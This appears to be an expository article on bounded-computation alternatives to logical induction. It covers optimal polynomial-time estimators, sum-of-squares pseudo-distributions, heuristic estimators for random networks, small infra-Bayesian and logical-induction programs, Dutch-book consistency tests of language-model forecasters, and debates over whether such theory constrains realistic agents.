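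Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately avoid judging the agent by the options it didn't take. They describe a choice between A and B in which A pays 0.25 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent chooses A, and B pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always chooses A earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because B would have paid 1. An agent that always chooses B has no regret but earns only 0.25, so minimising this kind of regret would make the agent earn less.

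The agent doesn't assign probabilities to sentences, so it lacks much of what makes logical induction interesting. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would imply some of logical induction's consistency properties. The agent also considers only the current round's reward, so the theory doesn't cover plans that give up reward now to get more later.

### The best estimate available in polynomial time

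Another approach keeps probabilities for mathematical questions but judges them by their average accuracy. The average is needed because, as MacFie (2017) explains in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, a program scored by its worst answer can't do better than answering 50% every time unless it can solve the problem exactly. MacFie also cites a theorem of Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma that implies a similar difficulty for markets. If a polynomial-time program prices instances of the satisfiability problem, some polynomial-time trader can make more than a fixed profit from its mistakes infinitely often, unless P = NP.

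Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, therefore assumes that the questions come from a known probability distribution. This is the setting of average-case complexity theory, which studies how hard a problem is on random inputs. For each size k, there is a distribution over questions x, each with a true answer of 0 or 1. A polynomial-time program P is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

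average of (P(x) − answer)² ≤ average of (Q(x) − answer)² + ε(k),

where ε(k) is an error that shrinks quickly as k grows. In the strictest version, it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other inverse power.

For example, suppose someone picks a secret string, scrambles it with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and publishes the result. If such functions exist, there are yes-or-no questions about the secret that no polynomial-time program can answer noticeably better than guessing. A program that always assigns 50% probability to "yes" is then optimal, with an average squared error of 0.25.

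These estimates obey approximate versions of the ordinary rules of probability. For instance, if two events can't both happen, the sum of their estimates is an optimal estimate for the event that either one happens, provided the original estimates meet a slightly stronger condition. Under some further assumptions, the estimates are also calibrated. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem nearly agree on average. But each estimator handles only one family of questions, whereas a logical inductor eventually assigns a probability to every sentence.

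### When optimal estimators exist

Kosoy proves that every problem of this kind has an optimal estimator if the program may receive *advice*, a short string that depends on the size of the question and the time allowed but not on the question itself. The proof uses the best short program as the advice. Finding that program may be extremely slow or impossible for any algorithm, so the theorem gives a fast estimator only to someone who already has the advice.

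No advice is necessary if a fast program can generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. The scrambling example qualifies, because whoever picks the secret knows the answer. Kosoy's estimator then works as follows:

1. It generates a sample of questions with answers.
2. It runs every program up to a certain length on the sample, with a time limit for each question.
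3. It picks the program with the lowest average squared error and runs it on the real question.

With a time limit of K steps, the maximum program length is about log₂ K bits, and the number of questions in the sample is the fourth power of that length. For K = 1,000,000, the maximum is 19 bits, which gives about a million programs and 130,321 questions. The estimator may need 1.4 × 10¹⁷ steps, or more than four years at a billion steps per second. The running time is polynomial in K, but all those steps cover only programs of up to 19 bits, about the length of two characters of text.

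The guarantee in these existence theorems is also weaker than the strictest version. It bounds a weighted sum of the errors over all time limits K, with weights proportional to 1/(K log K). Under these weights, the time limits from a million to a trillion steps count no more in total than those from a thousand to a million, so the estimator could do badly across the entire higher range without violating the theorem.

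Some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose all questions of size k have the same answer. At each size, either the program that always outputs yes or the one that always outputs no makes no errors. An optimal estimator has to do almost as well as both, so it must give the right answer a probability near 1 at every large size. This is impossible if the answers are too hard to compute in polynomial time. This argument doesn't apply to a logical inductor because its traders have to build up profits over many days, and neither always buying nor always selling would do that if the answers looked random.

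Kosoy shows that an optimal estimator exists for the hardest NP problems with inputs that a program can sample if the estimator gets advice of logarithmic length, but probably not if it gets no advice. It is an open question whether a constant amount of advice is enough.

### Consistency up to a certain degree

A reasoner with limited time could also use only simple checks for whether its probabilities are consistent. *Pseudo-distributions*, from a family of optimisation methods called sum-of-squares, do this for a fixed set of yes-or-no facts. MacFie cites them as a case in which Bayesian thinking helps in designing algorithms.

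In the earlier example, a host wants to divide five guests at a round table between two rooms, and each guest is an enemy of both neighbours. Let xᵢ be 1 or −1 depending on guest i's room. A pseudo-distribution of degree 2 assigns an expected value to each product xᵢxⱼ. The only consistency requirement is that the square of any weighted sum of the x's has an expected value of at least zero. Every real probability distribution meets this requirement, because squares are never negative, but so do some sets of numbers that don't come from a real distribution.

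For example, we can represent the five guests by arrows of equal length from one point, with 144° between neighbours, and use the cosine of the angle between two arrows as the expected product. These numbers pass because the squared length of any combination of arrows is never negative. Neighbours then have an expected product of −0.81, or a 90% chance of being in different rooms. The expected number of separated neighbouring pairs is 4.52, although no division separates more than four.

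Degree 4 applies the same test to squares that contain products of two x's. Of any three guests, at least two must share a room, so their three expected products must add up to at least −1, and degree 4 is enough to enforce this. For three guests in a row, the arrows give −1.31, so they fail the test. In this example, degree 4 brings the limit down to the correct answer of four pairs.

The amount of computation rises steeply with the degree. A program looks for a pseudo-distribution using a square table of expected values. For 100 yes-or-no facts, the table has 101 rows at degree 2, 5,051 at degree 4 and about 79 million at degree 10. For any fixed degree, the program can find an approximate solution in polynomial time. The result is consistent in a precise but limited sense. Unlike a logical inductor, a pseudo-distribution doesn't learn from a growing list of theorems, and its numbers aren't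 guaranteed to match how often similar statements turn out to be true.

### Estimates without proofs or samples

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, studies *heuristic estimators*. These estimate a mathematical quantity from arguments that fall short of proof, typically by treating things as unrelated until an argument shows a connection. Kosoy gives an everyday example. About one number in 16 near 7,614,829 is prime, but this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to a little over 20%. (It is in fact 271 × 28,099.)

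*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), the center's most recent result, takes a particular neural network with random weights and estimates its average output over random inputs. The weights determine this average exactly, so the only uncertainty is logical. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs.

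Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates a summary of the distribution at each layer in turn, without running the network on any inputs. The summary consists of *cumulants*, which are averages, variances and covariances, and higher-order numbers that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. For example, if a unit's input follows a standard bell curve and the unit replaces negative values with zero, a formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer exactly bell-shaped or independent. The method keeps cumulants only up to a chosen order and ignores the rest.

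For a network with n units per layer, sampling takes on the order of n²/ε² steps to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes on the order of n/ε² steps when ε is at most about 1/n. With n = 256 and ε = 1/256, that is about 17 million steps instead of 4.3 billion, ignoring constant factors. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of this width, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

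The advantage was greater for rare outputs, which samples seldom include. Earlier work by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, published in 2025, studied the same difficulty in language models. Wu and colleagues hope that training with such estimates could make rare but catastrophic failures much less likely.

The theorem is about accuracy averaged over random weights, for networks of a fixed depth whose units compute polynomials. It doesn't apply to trained networks, whose weights are far from random. The researchers also worked out in advance which cumulants to follow and how to calculate them, whereas a logical inductor effectively chooses its own arguments by shifting influence towards successful traders.

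### Costs and guarantees compared

In the table, t is the round, T the number of rounds, and g(t) the time each hypothesis takes.

| Method | What it gives up | Running time | What it still guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIA with linear-time traders | Resistance to slower traders | Near-linear for the traders, but still exponential for prices and plausible worlds | No linear-time trader makes unbounded profit at bounded risk |
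| Defensive forecasting with k tests | All other tests, and questions with delayed answers | About 30k test evaluations per forecast | Average error of at most √(k/T) on each test |
| Agents of Oesterheld and colleagues | Probabilities for sentences, and planning ahead | g(t) · q(t), with q growing as slowly as desired | In the limit, at least the average reward that a fast program can show to be available |
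| Kosoy's optimal estimators, for questions that come with sample answers | Questions outside one random family | Polynomial | Nearly the lowest average squared error of any polynomial-time program, over most time limits |
| Pseudo-distributions of degree d | Full consistency, and learning from proofs | Polynomial for each fixed d, with an exponent that grows with d | No inconsistency that squares up to degree d can reveal |
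| Cumulant method of Wu and colleagues | All questions except average outputs of random networks | About n/ε² for width n | Mean squared error of about ε², averaged over random weights |

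## Programs that have been built and what they showed

Little of this theory has been implemented. One program runs infra-Bayesian agents on choices between two options, and another runs LIA on two or three sentences. The largest experiments measure how much guaranteed profit a bookmaker could make by betting against language models' stated probabilities.

### An infra-Bayesian agent

In May 2026, researchers published the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, as a proof of concept. It handles problems that start over each round and have finitely many outcomes.

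The program stores only the extreme points of an infradistribution, each with its scale and offset, because the worst case for a policy is always at an extreme point, as in the tiger example. After an observation, it updates each point separately. This is enough because the update is linear and creates no new extreme points. To choose an action, the program applies the worst-case rule to a list of candidate policies.

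The work per round grows with the number of policies times the number of extreme points, and either number can become very large. For example, a list of randomised policies with probabilities in steps of 1% has 101 entries for two actions and about 4 trillion for ten. The main experiments involve only two actions, so they need very little computation.

The first test compared the program with an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits. Both agents had the same hypotheses and random numbers, and the infra-Bayesian belief was stored as a single point. The minimum over one point is that point's expected reward, so the agents should behave identically, and they did.

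In the next problem, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, possibly an adversary, picks both probabilities anew each round, so past rewards don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the lowest probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, and always plays arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would keep playing arm 2 even after a long series of high rewards from arm 1.

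Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one pair of probabilities at a corner of the range. An agent certain that arm 1 is better always plays it, and loses 0.5 a round relative to the better arm if the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, and loses at most 0.3 a round, when the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. But these Bayesian agents are weak baselines, because one that considered every pair of probabilities in the range equally likely would expect 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2, and would also always play arm 2.

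### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the environment depends on the agent's policy. The agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1. The opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. At 55% accuracy, either choice earns $5.50 on average.

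In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both when it was below. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, recommends taking both boxes at every accuracy because the predictor has already filled them. The program avoids this mistake because it evaluates whole policies, including their effect on the prediction.

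The program is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so it has nothing to learn. Planning is also easy. The expected reward is linear in the probability of taking one box, so the best policy is either always to take one box or always to take both.

### The trap bandit

In the last experiment, the agent does have to learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the arms do nothing else. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The published results are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of this loss each time the agent plays that arm.

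The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is which, but not to whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents assign probabilities to both. The Bayesian agents below are greedy, meaning they always play the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret here is the reward lost compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
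|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the correct prior, without knowing how common risky worlds are. The Bayesian with the wrong prior keeps playing the trapped arm. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. With the wrong prior, this barely helped, and 64.5% of runs still had a catastrophe.

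A prior has to be very wrong to do this much damage. In a risky world, the trap reduces the agent's reward by an average of 10 each time the agent plays the trapped arm, while the arm's advantage in ordinary rewards is only 0.4. A Bayesian that knew which arm was which would therefore avoid the trapped arm if it gave the risky world a probability above 4%.

In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gives it a median regret of 39.6, almost the 40 it would get by playing the worse arm in every round. Longer runs would increase this regret in proportion, because the agent learns which arm gives a reward more often and then permanently avoids that arm.

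The regret theorems use a more lenient benchmark. Suppose each hypothesis specifies which arm gives a reward more often, but not whether the world is safe. A player who knows the true hypothesis can then guarantee only 0.3 a round, by playing the worse arm. Against this benchmark, the infra-Bayesian agent has almost no regret in the safe worlds.

These experiments show that the update rule and the worst-case choice can run as a program, and that they can prevent disasters when a prior is badly wrong. They provide little evidence about tractability because the hypothesis spaces are so small. The researchers leave large hypothesis spaces, continuous states and multi-step decisions for future work. The program also doesn't test the polynomial-time learner for linear robust bandits, which Kosoy and Pathak present as pseudocode with a proof.

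### Logical induction in Python

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a small package that accompanies a guide for software engineers. It implements LIA's main steps and, according to its description, puts simplicity before efficiency.

The main simplification is that the user supplies one new trader each day, along with a new observation, because LIA's full list of traders would make even a short test impractical. This removes most of the work of running traders, but the prices then have to resist exploitation only by the traders that the user thought of.

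The package still searches for prices by brute force. For each list of prices, it checks every way of labelling the sentences true or false. It also writes each trader's budget limit into the trading formula by pasting in copies of the original formula, and the number of copies grows exponentially with the number of sentences. Even without these two steps, there would be about a million possible lists for three sentences and about 10²⁰ for ten if prices were in whole cents.

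The search works as intended for one simple trader. This trader buys a share in "Socrates is a man" at prices below 80 cents, and its order shrinks to zero around that price. The program finds a price of 80 cents, where the trader buys nothing.

The package's example runs for two days and prices at most three sentences. After the first day, "the sky is blue" costs $1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" costs nothing. After the second day, the two prices are swapped. The first day's prices are inconsistent, since the sky can't be blue without being blue or green. Someone could sell a share in the first sentence for $1, get a share in the second for free, and make at least $1 whatever colour the sky is.

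The program has to find prices at which the supplied traders gain almost nothing, and absurd prices can meet that requirement when there are only one or two traders, so these prices don't mean that the program is faulty. The example shows that LIA's steps can run on a tiny problem, which the proof of computability already implied. Its prices don't indicate how well a logical inductor would reason after a realistic amount of computation.

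### Betting against language models

No test over a finite period can show whether a program is a logical inductor, but a researcher can check whether its probabilities are consistent on a given day. The researcher asks the program several logically related questions, treats its answers as prices, and looks for a Dutch book. A logical inductor could fail this test on any particular day, because logical induction guarantees consistency only in the limit.

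Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles and combined them into groups whose probabilities should obey one of ten rules. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add to 100%. Another is that the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A equals the probability of both. They gave most forecasters 5,000 groups of questions, asking each question separately.

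A group counted as a failure if the guaranteed profit was at least as large as the profit guaranteed against a forecaster who gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. On the prediction-market questions, o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 56% of those on reworded questions. It failed only 24% of the checks on "and", which require the probability of "A and B" to lie within a range rather than equal a particular number.

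More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For the rule about B given A, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.92 on the prediction-market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the rule about opposites, it was 0.60 on the prediction-market questions and −0.36 on the news questions, so not every kind of consistency is a useful sign of accuracy.

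They also tried to repair the forecasts by asking a model related questions and adjusting its answers until they agreed. This doesn't guarantee consistency, because the adjusted answers may conflict with one another. Suppose a model gives a question 50%, a rewording 60%, and a rewording of the rewording 70%. Reconciling each question with its rewording gives about 55% for the first and 65% for the second, which still disagree. Repeating the procedure helps, but if every round asks its questions afresh, each round on pairs doubles the number of forecasts, so four rounds take 16 forecasts for one answer. In experiments, the repairs made a model more consistent on the rules used for the repairs, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules.

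### Newer models and richer questions

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. For each of 100 pairs of a stock and a date, they showed a model the previous 60 daily returns and asked about the next one. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that combine at least one of the ranges but not all four. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model couldn't see its other answers.

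The measure is the largest profit that a bookmaker can guarantee for each dollar staked. In one case, a model assigned a 40% chance to a small fall and 38.33% to a small rise, but 81.67% to "a small fall or a small rise". A bookmaker who stakes a third of a dollar on each of the first two events and a third of a dollar against the combined one gains about 1.1 cents whatever happens.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. By the same measure, the Python package's first-day sky prices score 50 cents. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more consistent ones were again usually more accurate.

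Andrews and Sarkar then used GPT-OSS-120B to find out what makes inconsistency worse. Asking about two stocks together, or about several days, increased it. Even with the number of questions fixed, choosing ones with closer logical connections raised the guaranteed profit by about 0.1 cents per dollar for two stocks and 0.2 cents for two days. Irrelevant remarks, such as the person asking mentioning a gut feeling of around 70%, also raised it, in some cases by a factor of ten. Randomness explains little of the inconsistency, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions.

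When the same model answered all 14 questions at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking all the questions together works for a short list, but the number of possible outcomes quadruples with each extra day, from 256 for four days to about a trillion for 20. The method used to find the best bets has to allow for every outcome, so even measuring inconsistency this way soon becomes impractical.

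### Bookmakers with small books

Limiting how many statements the bookmaker can combine keeps the measurement tractable. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, points out that for any fixed limit, checking all the permitted bets takes polynomial time, whereas checking full consistency is NP-hard. With 1,000 statements, there are about 166 million groups of three, which a computer can check, but about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, which are too many. As with pseudo-distributions, the faster check misses some inconsistencies.

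Dragonevskiy measured the guaranteed profit from bets on two or three statements at a time for four small open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Dragonevskiy had decided beforehand to drop the project if the median profit was below 5 cents per dollar for every model. All four medians were below that threshold, and the highest was 2.4 cents.

A later analysis found much larger inconsistencies between formats. When a model answered the same question in Russian as yes-or-no and in English as true-or-false, a bookmaker could make an average profit of 15 cents per dollar from the smallest model and 6 cents from the largest. A profit of 15 cents corresponds to a gap of 30 percentage points between the two answers. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities but very inconsistent about mountain heights and river lengths.

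A low score can also be a sign of overconfidence. Andrews and Sarkar note that someone certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. Dragonevskiy found that the 7-billion-parameter model gave answers close to 0% or 100% on almost all the questions where it appeared consistent, so its low scores are weak evidence that it handles uncertainty well.

Dragonevskiy also trained the smallest model to resist bookmakers by penalizing it for every profitable pair of bets on opposites or on the two formats. This is much easier than LIA's task, because the bookmaker can use only two kinds of bet and has to profit immediately. In two of the four runs in the first attempt, the model became consistent by losing accuracy. Some of its answers in those runs were near 50%, and others were extreme but unrelated to the truth.

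A second attempt added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on known facts. Over ten runs, the typical profit from bets on opposites was 0.15 cents per dollar, compared with 28 cents after ordinary training. The average profit from bets across formats fell from 11.6 cents to 4.1. Accuracy on new facts was about the same, at 85% compared with 83%. The model also became more consistent on three-statement bets about transitivity (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C), which the training had not included.

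The improvement on opposites came partly from the accuracy penalty, which alone reduced the profit to about 12 cents. The penalty did not help across formats, where the whole improvement came from the bookmaker. With the same settings, the 7-billion-parameter model also learned to resist bets on opposites, but in one of four runs its accuracy on facts fell to 51%, about the same as guessing.

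## Whether these results constrain realistic agents

The programs built so far are too small to show whether the theory matters for agents that people might use, so researchers have mostly relied on theoretical arguments. They disagree about how far theorems about unlimited time, or about the worst possible problem, apply to a machine that runs for a few years on ordinary problems.

### A guarantee without a date

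The blogger nostalgebraist, posting as IAFF User 240 in a forum discussion of logical induction, argued that the criterion is too weak to be of much interest. It requires every trader's profit to be bounded, but it sets no deadline for the market to correct the mistakes that traders profit from. The theorems about inductors also rely on many different traders, and on any given day only finitely many of them have joined LIA's mixture. The criterion therefore can't be used to tell which of the promised properties hold on day 1,000.

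Nostalgebraist compared this with two ways of finding where a function equals zero. For example, x² − 2 is zero at √2. Newton's method starts with a guess, follows the tangent to the curve at that point down to zero, and uses the result as the next guess. Starting from 1, it reaches 665,857/470,832 in four steps, which is correct to 11 decimal places. The other method tries every fraction in some arbitrary order. If it goes through the fractions between 1 and 2 from the smallest denominator up, it reaches the same fraction after about 67 billion attempts, and a worse order could take far longer. Both methods eventually get arbitrarily close to √2, so a theorem that guaranteed only this wouldn't distinguish them.

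Suppose LIA were modified to stop adding traders after some number too large to write out. It would lose all the guarantees that come with being a logical inductor, but its prices would match the original algorithm's for longer than a human lifetime. Since an inductor's prices can be wrong for any finite period, the criterion alone doesn't rule out anything a machine might do in a finite time.

Another participant accepted that theorems about the long run can be encouraging. An algorithm that takes n¹² steps is impractical, but it suggests that a practical one may exist. The participant doubted that logical induction offers the same encouragement, because no program can calculate how many days the prices need to become accurate. Even if each day's prices could be computed quickly, they might take too many days to become accurate.

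Kosoy replied that half of theoretical computer science consists of results about the long run, and that LIA was meant to show that certain goals are achievable at all. No learner can guarantee that it will learn each pattern by a set date. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for the first million days, no learner, human or machine, can tell them apart before then.

Another commenter pointed out that a deadline covering all traders at once would also be impossible to meet. Suppose the answer to a very long calculation is a three-digit code, and the market prices each of the 1,000 possibilities at a tenth of a cent. A trader whose program happens to contain the right code can turn $1 into $1,000. Longer codes allow gains of any size, and there are always harder calculations to come, so there is no day after which every trader's gains are small.

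A market can instead promise to limit each trader's total gain. Kosoy gives such a limit for markets built like LIA, where the designer decides how much weight each trader gets and how to divide it among copies with different budgets. A trader whose losses stay below b dollars can gain at most

(average budget) ÷ (the trader's weight × the fraction of that weight on budgets above b).

With LIA's weights, which halve with every trader and every extra dollar, the limit for trader 20 is about $2.1 billion if its losses stay within $10. If trader k instead had a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), and its copy with budget c had a share of that weight proportional to 1/c³, the limit would be about $153,000. (The earlier figure of $3.2 billion for LIA is higher because it also allows for the dollar that LIA's mixture can gain.)

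This guarantee covers finite periods, and it doesn't follow from the criterion. But it limits a trader's gains without limiting how many days the trader takes to make them, so most of the gains might come very late. The limit is also useful only for traders near the front of the list. Kosoy agreed that ordering the traders means guessing which patterns are likely, and would put simple programs first. People make a similar guess when they fit a curve by trying low-degree polynomials first, which works because most curves they meet are fairly smooth. Nobody has shown that any order of traders would give accurate prices for mathematical statements within a feasible time. Nostalgebraist's argument therefore succeeds against the criterion, and LIA's stronger guarantee answers only part of it.

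### Ideals that nobody could run

Some researchers argue that studying algorithms nobody could run is a necessary first step. The essay *Unbounded analysis* argues that someone who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power can't solve it with a real computer either. It gives the example of Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess. A faster machine wouldn't have helped Poe write a chess program without the idea of searching through a tree of moves and replies.

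Claude Shannon described that search in 1950, in the first paper on computer chess. A perfect player would follow every possible game to its end, but Shannon estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ possible games. He therefore proposed looking only a few moves ahead and estimating which side was winning, and chess programs used this method for decades.

Solomonoff induction scales down in a similar way. If a program of K bits computes the true probabilities for a sequence of 0s and 1s, the squared errors of Solomonoff's predictions add up to at most about 0.35 · K on average, however long the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 347. No computer can consider every program, but almost the same proof gives a limit of about 3.5 for a predictor that starts with 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, one of which is true. This predictor is easy to run if its hypotheses are. In 2011,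 Joel Veness and colleagues described an agent that approximated Solomonoff's method with a restricted class of predictors and learned to play simple games, including a version of Pac-Man.

In both cases, researchers could scale the ideal down until it could run on a computer and still keep a weaker version of what made it attractive. Logical induction does not scale down as well. An inductor with a short list of traders still limits their gains, but most of the theorems about inductors need the full list, and finding prices can still be hard. One commenter who uses logical induction in research thought it unlikely that any practical algorithm would look much like it, because fixed points are so hard to find.

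Ten years after the paper, that prediction has held up. Appel and Kosoy's betting market draws on logical induction, and Oesterheld and colleagues' auction addresses some of the same problems, but both are constructions in proofs. No published method in practical use seems to have grown out of logical induction.

Garrabrant and colleagues also had other uses in mind. Slides by Andrew Critch, one of the paper's five authors, list using inductors to ask new questions about AI alignment as a way forward. For example, a designer may want an agent to trust its own later beliefs without first working out what they will be. Logical inductors come to trust their future prices more than their present ones, which at least shows that the aim is consistent. This use doesn't require running the algorithm, but it assumes that the ideal resembles the agents people will build.

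Richard Ngo questioned that assumption, which he called "realism about rationality", in September 2018. He thought that people who expected a simple theory of ideal reasoning were treating intelligence like momentum, which physicists can define in a short equation. Ngo thought intelligence was more like an organism's evolutionary fitness, which biologists can't define that way because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, people also disagree about what the disagreement is.

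Kosoy replied that a general theory can be much simpler than any of the things it covers. A theory of planets is simpler than a full description of the Earth, and a theory of intelligence might likewise be simpler than a description of any one mind. Another commenter objected that algorithms tend to become more complicated as they improve. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, and methods that take about n^2.8 and n^2.4 steps are progressively harder to describe. Kosoy answered that the simple method is enough for anyone who only wants polynomial time. That is true, but an engineer would care about the difference between n³ and n^2.4 steps, which is a factor of about 60 for n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

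Ngo has since moved to a view very close to the one the essay criticised. Others said their work never depended on that view. One researcher in the field didn't believe in a single true theory of rationality but found intelligence and agency too confusing to work on AI safety without studying them first.

### Who would exploit the agent

A more direct argument for relevance is that if a market isn't a logical inductor, some polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits from it at limited risk. No polynomial-time market is a logical inductor, so every polynomial-time market can be exploited this way.

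In the proof, the adversary runs a copy of the market's own program and bets on sentences about the market's prices. It therefore needs the market's source code and at least as much computing power as the market. The market also has to accept bets of any size on any sentence at its posted price, whereas a real agent could refuse to bet on its own prices.

The trader may also have to wait a very long time for its bets to settle. Suppose the market takes n³ steps on day n, and the shortest proof that settles sentence n has about n³ characters because it has to follow those steps. If the deductive process releases proofs of up to n characters by day n, a bet made on day 10 closes on day 1,000. A bet made that day closes on day 1 billion, and the one after that on day 10²⁷. Even if each "day" took a second, the trader would close only two bets in its first 32 years. Raising its stakes wouldn't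 shorten the wait. A deductive process that ran the market's program and announced the results would settle the bets much sooner, so the danger depends heavily on how quickly the deductive process settles them.

The definition of exploitation also differs from what an agent's owner would worry about. A trader exploits the market if it gains a cent every thousand years, forever and without risk, but not if it takes a billion dollars in the first year and nothing afterwards.

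Andrews and Sarkar have already found bets against language models that a bookmaker could make without source code or an infinite future. The models weren't betting, but such bets would matter more for an agent that made many separate deals with strangers, since it couldn't consider all the deals at once.

Whether inconsistency is bad when nobody profits from it is a separate question. Ngo described the belief that inconsistency is very bad, even for someone good at avoiding Dutch books, as one mark of realism about rationality. Avoiding exploitation may also require less than people expect. According to Critch's slides, a gambler doesn't need built-in rules of logic, because a good method of balancing bets learns to imitate them. The gambler also seemed, so far, to need good calibration only on bets that settle soon enough. Such an agent could still be badly calibrated on questions that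 take a long time to settle.

### Rates and running times together

Kosoy treats theorems that ignore computing time as an early stage of the work. In the discussion with nostalgebraist, Kosoy expected both Solomonoff induction and logical induction to have efficient counterparts for some large, natural class of problems, although nobody knew them yet, which Kosoy thought was probably a good thing. Kosoy cited neural networks as a precedent. Finding the network that best fits the data is NP-hard in general, but gradient descent often finds a good one, and nobody knew why. Kosoy expected mathematicians to identify a large class of problems on which gradient descent provably works.

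Kosoy's research has since moved in this direction. The 2024 thesis bounded regret but not computing time, and two years later Kosoy and Pathak bounded both for a special case. They cite the suggestion that efficient learners for environments outside their hypotheses are crucial for solving alignment, and call their result a small step towards that.

They also insist that the two bounds must be used together, because a learner with only a bound on its running time can stall, although the logical induction criterion requires neither bound.

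Bounds that ignore computing time are still useful as a first step, because they show which goals no amount of computation can reach. For example, anyone who knows Kosoy's lower bound for hypotheses close to inequalities won't look for a fast algorithm that achieves √T regret on them in many dimensions.

Even a theorem with both bounds may barely constrain a machine that someone could build. Kosoy and Pathak's √T bound is uninformative for billions of rounds, even in the simplest case. Their theorem also requires each round to start afresh, which is not true of most of what a robot or a software agent does. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that learning with partial hypotheses doesn't always require an exponential search. For a particular task, an engineer would learn more from a few test runs.

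### What a hardness proof forbids

Impossibility proofs seem to apply more widely than a guarantee for LIA, which covers only LIA, because a proof that no program can do something covers every program. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild extends this to rationality, arguing that a norm doesn't bind any real agent if no computable agent can follow it. Lopez-Wild applies this principle to probabilities that add up correctly for finitely many events but not for infinitely many. No program can compute them on the kinds of spaces the paper considers, so Lopez-Wild concludes that real agents shouldn't be held to a theory that allows them.

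The principle leaves out limits on time and memory so that the same norms apply to a person, a laptop and a dog. By this standard, the logical induction criterion could be a norm for real agents, because LIA is computable and satisfies it. The criterion could not be a norm if norms had to be achievable in polynomial time.

Philosophers disagree about whether such limits excuse failures of rationality. As Lopez-Wild recounts, Jennifer Carr argues that there is no principled way to decide which limits do. People tend to excuse a poor memory but not a bias, and Carr thinks this is only a convention. David Thorstad replies that fixed features of a mind, such as working memory capacity, should count as excuses, and he accepts that what is rational then differs between agents.

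Polynomial time might be a compromise because, as Aaronson notes, almost no details of a computer's design affect whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time. But some polynomial algorithms are too slow to run, and some exponential ones are fast. For example, an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps needs only about 22,000 when n is a billion. Aaronson replies that in practice polynomial algorithms have usually turned out to be fast and exponential ones slow, though no theorem guarantees this.

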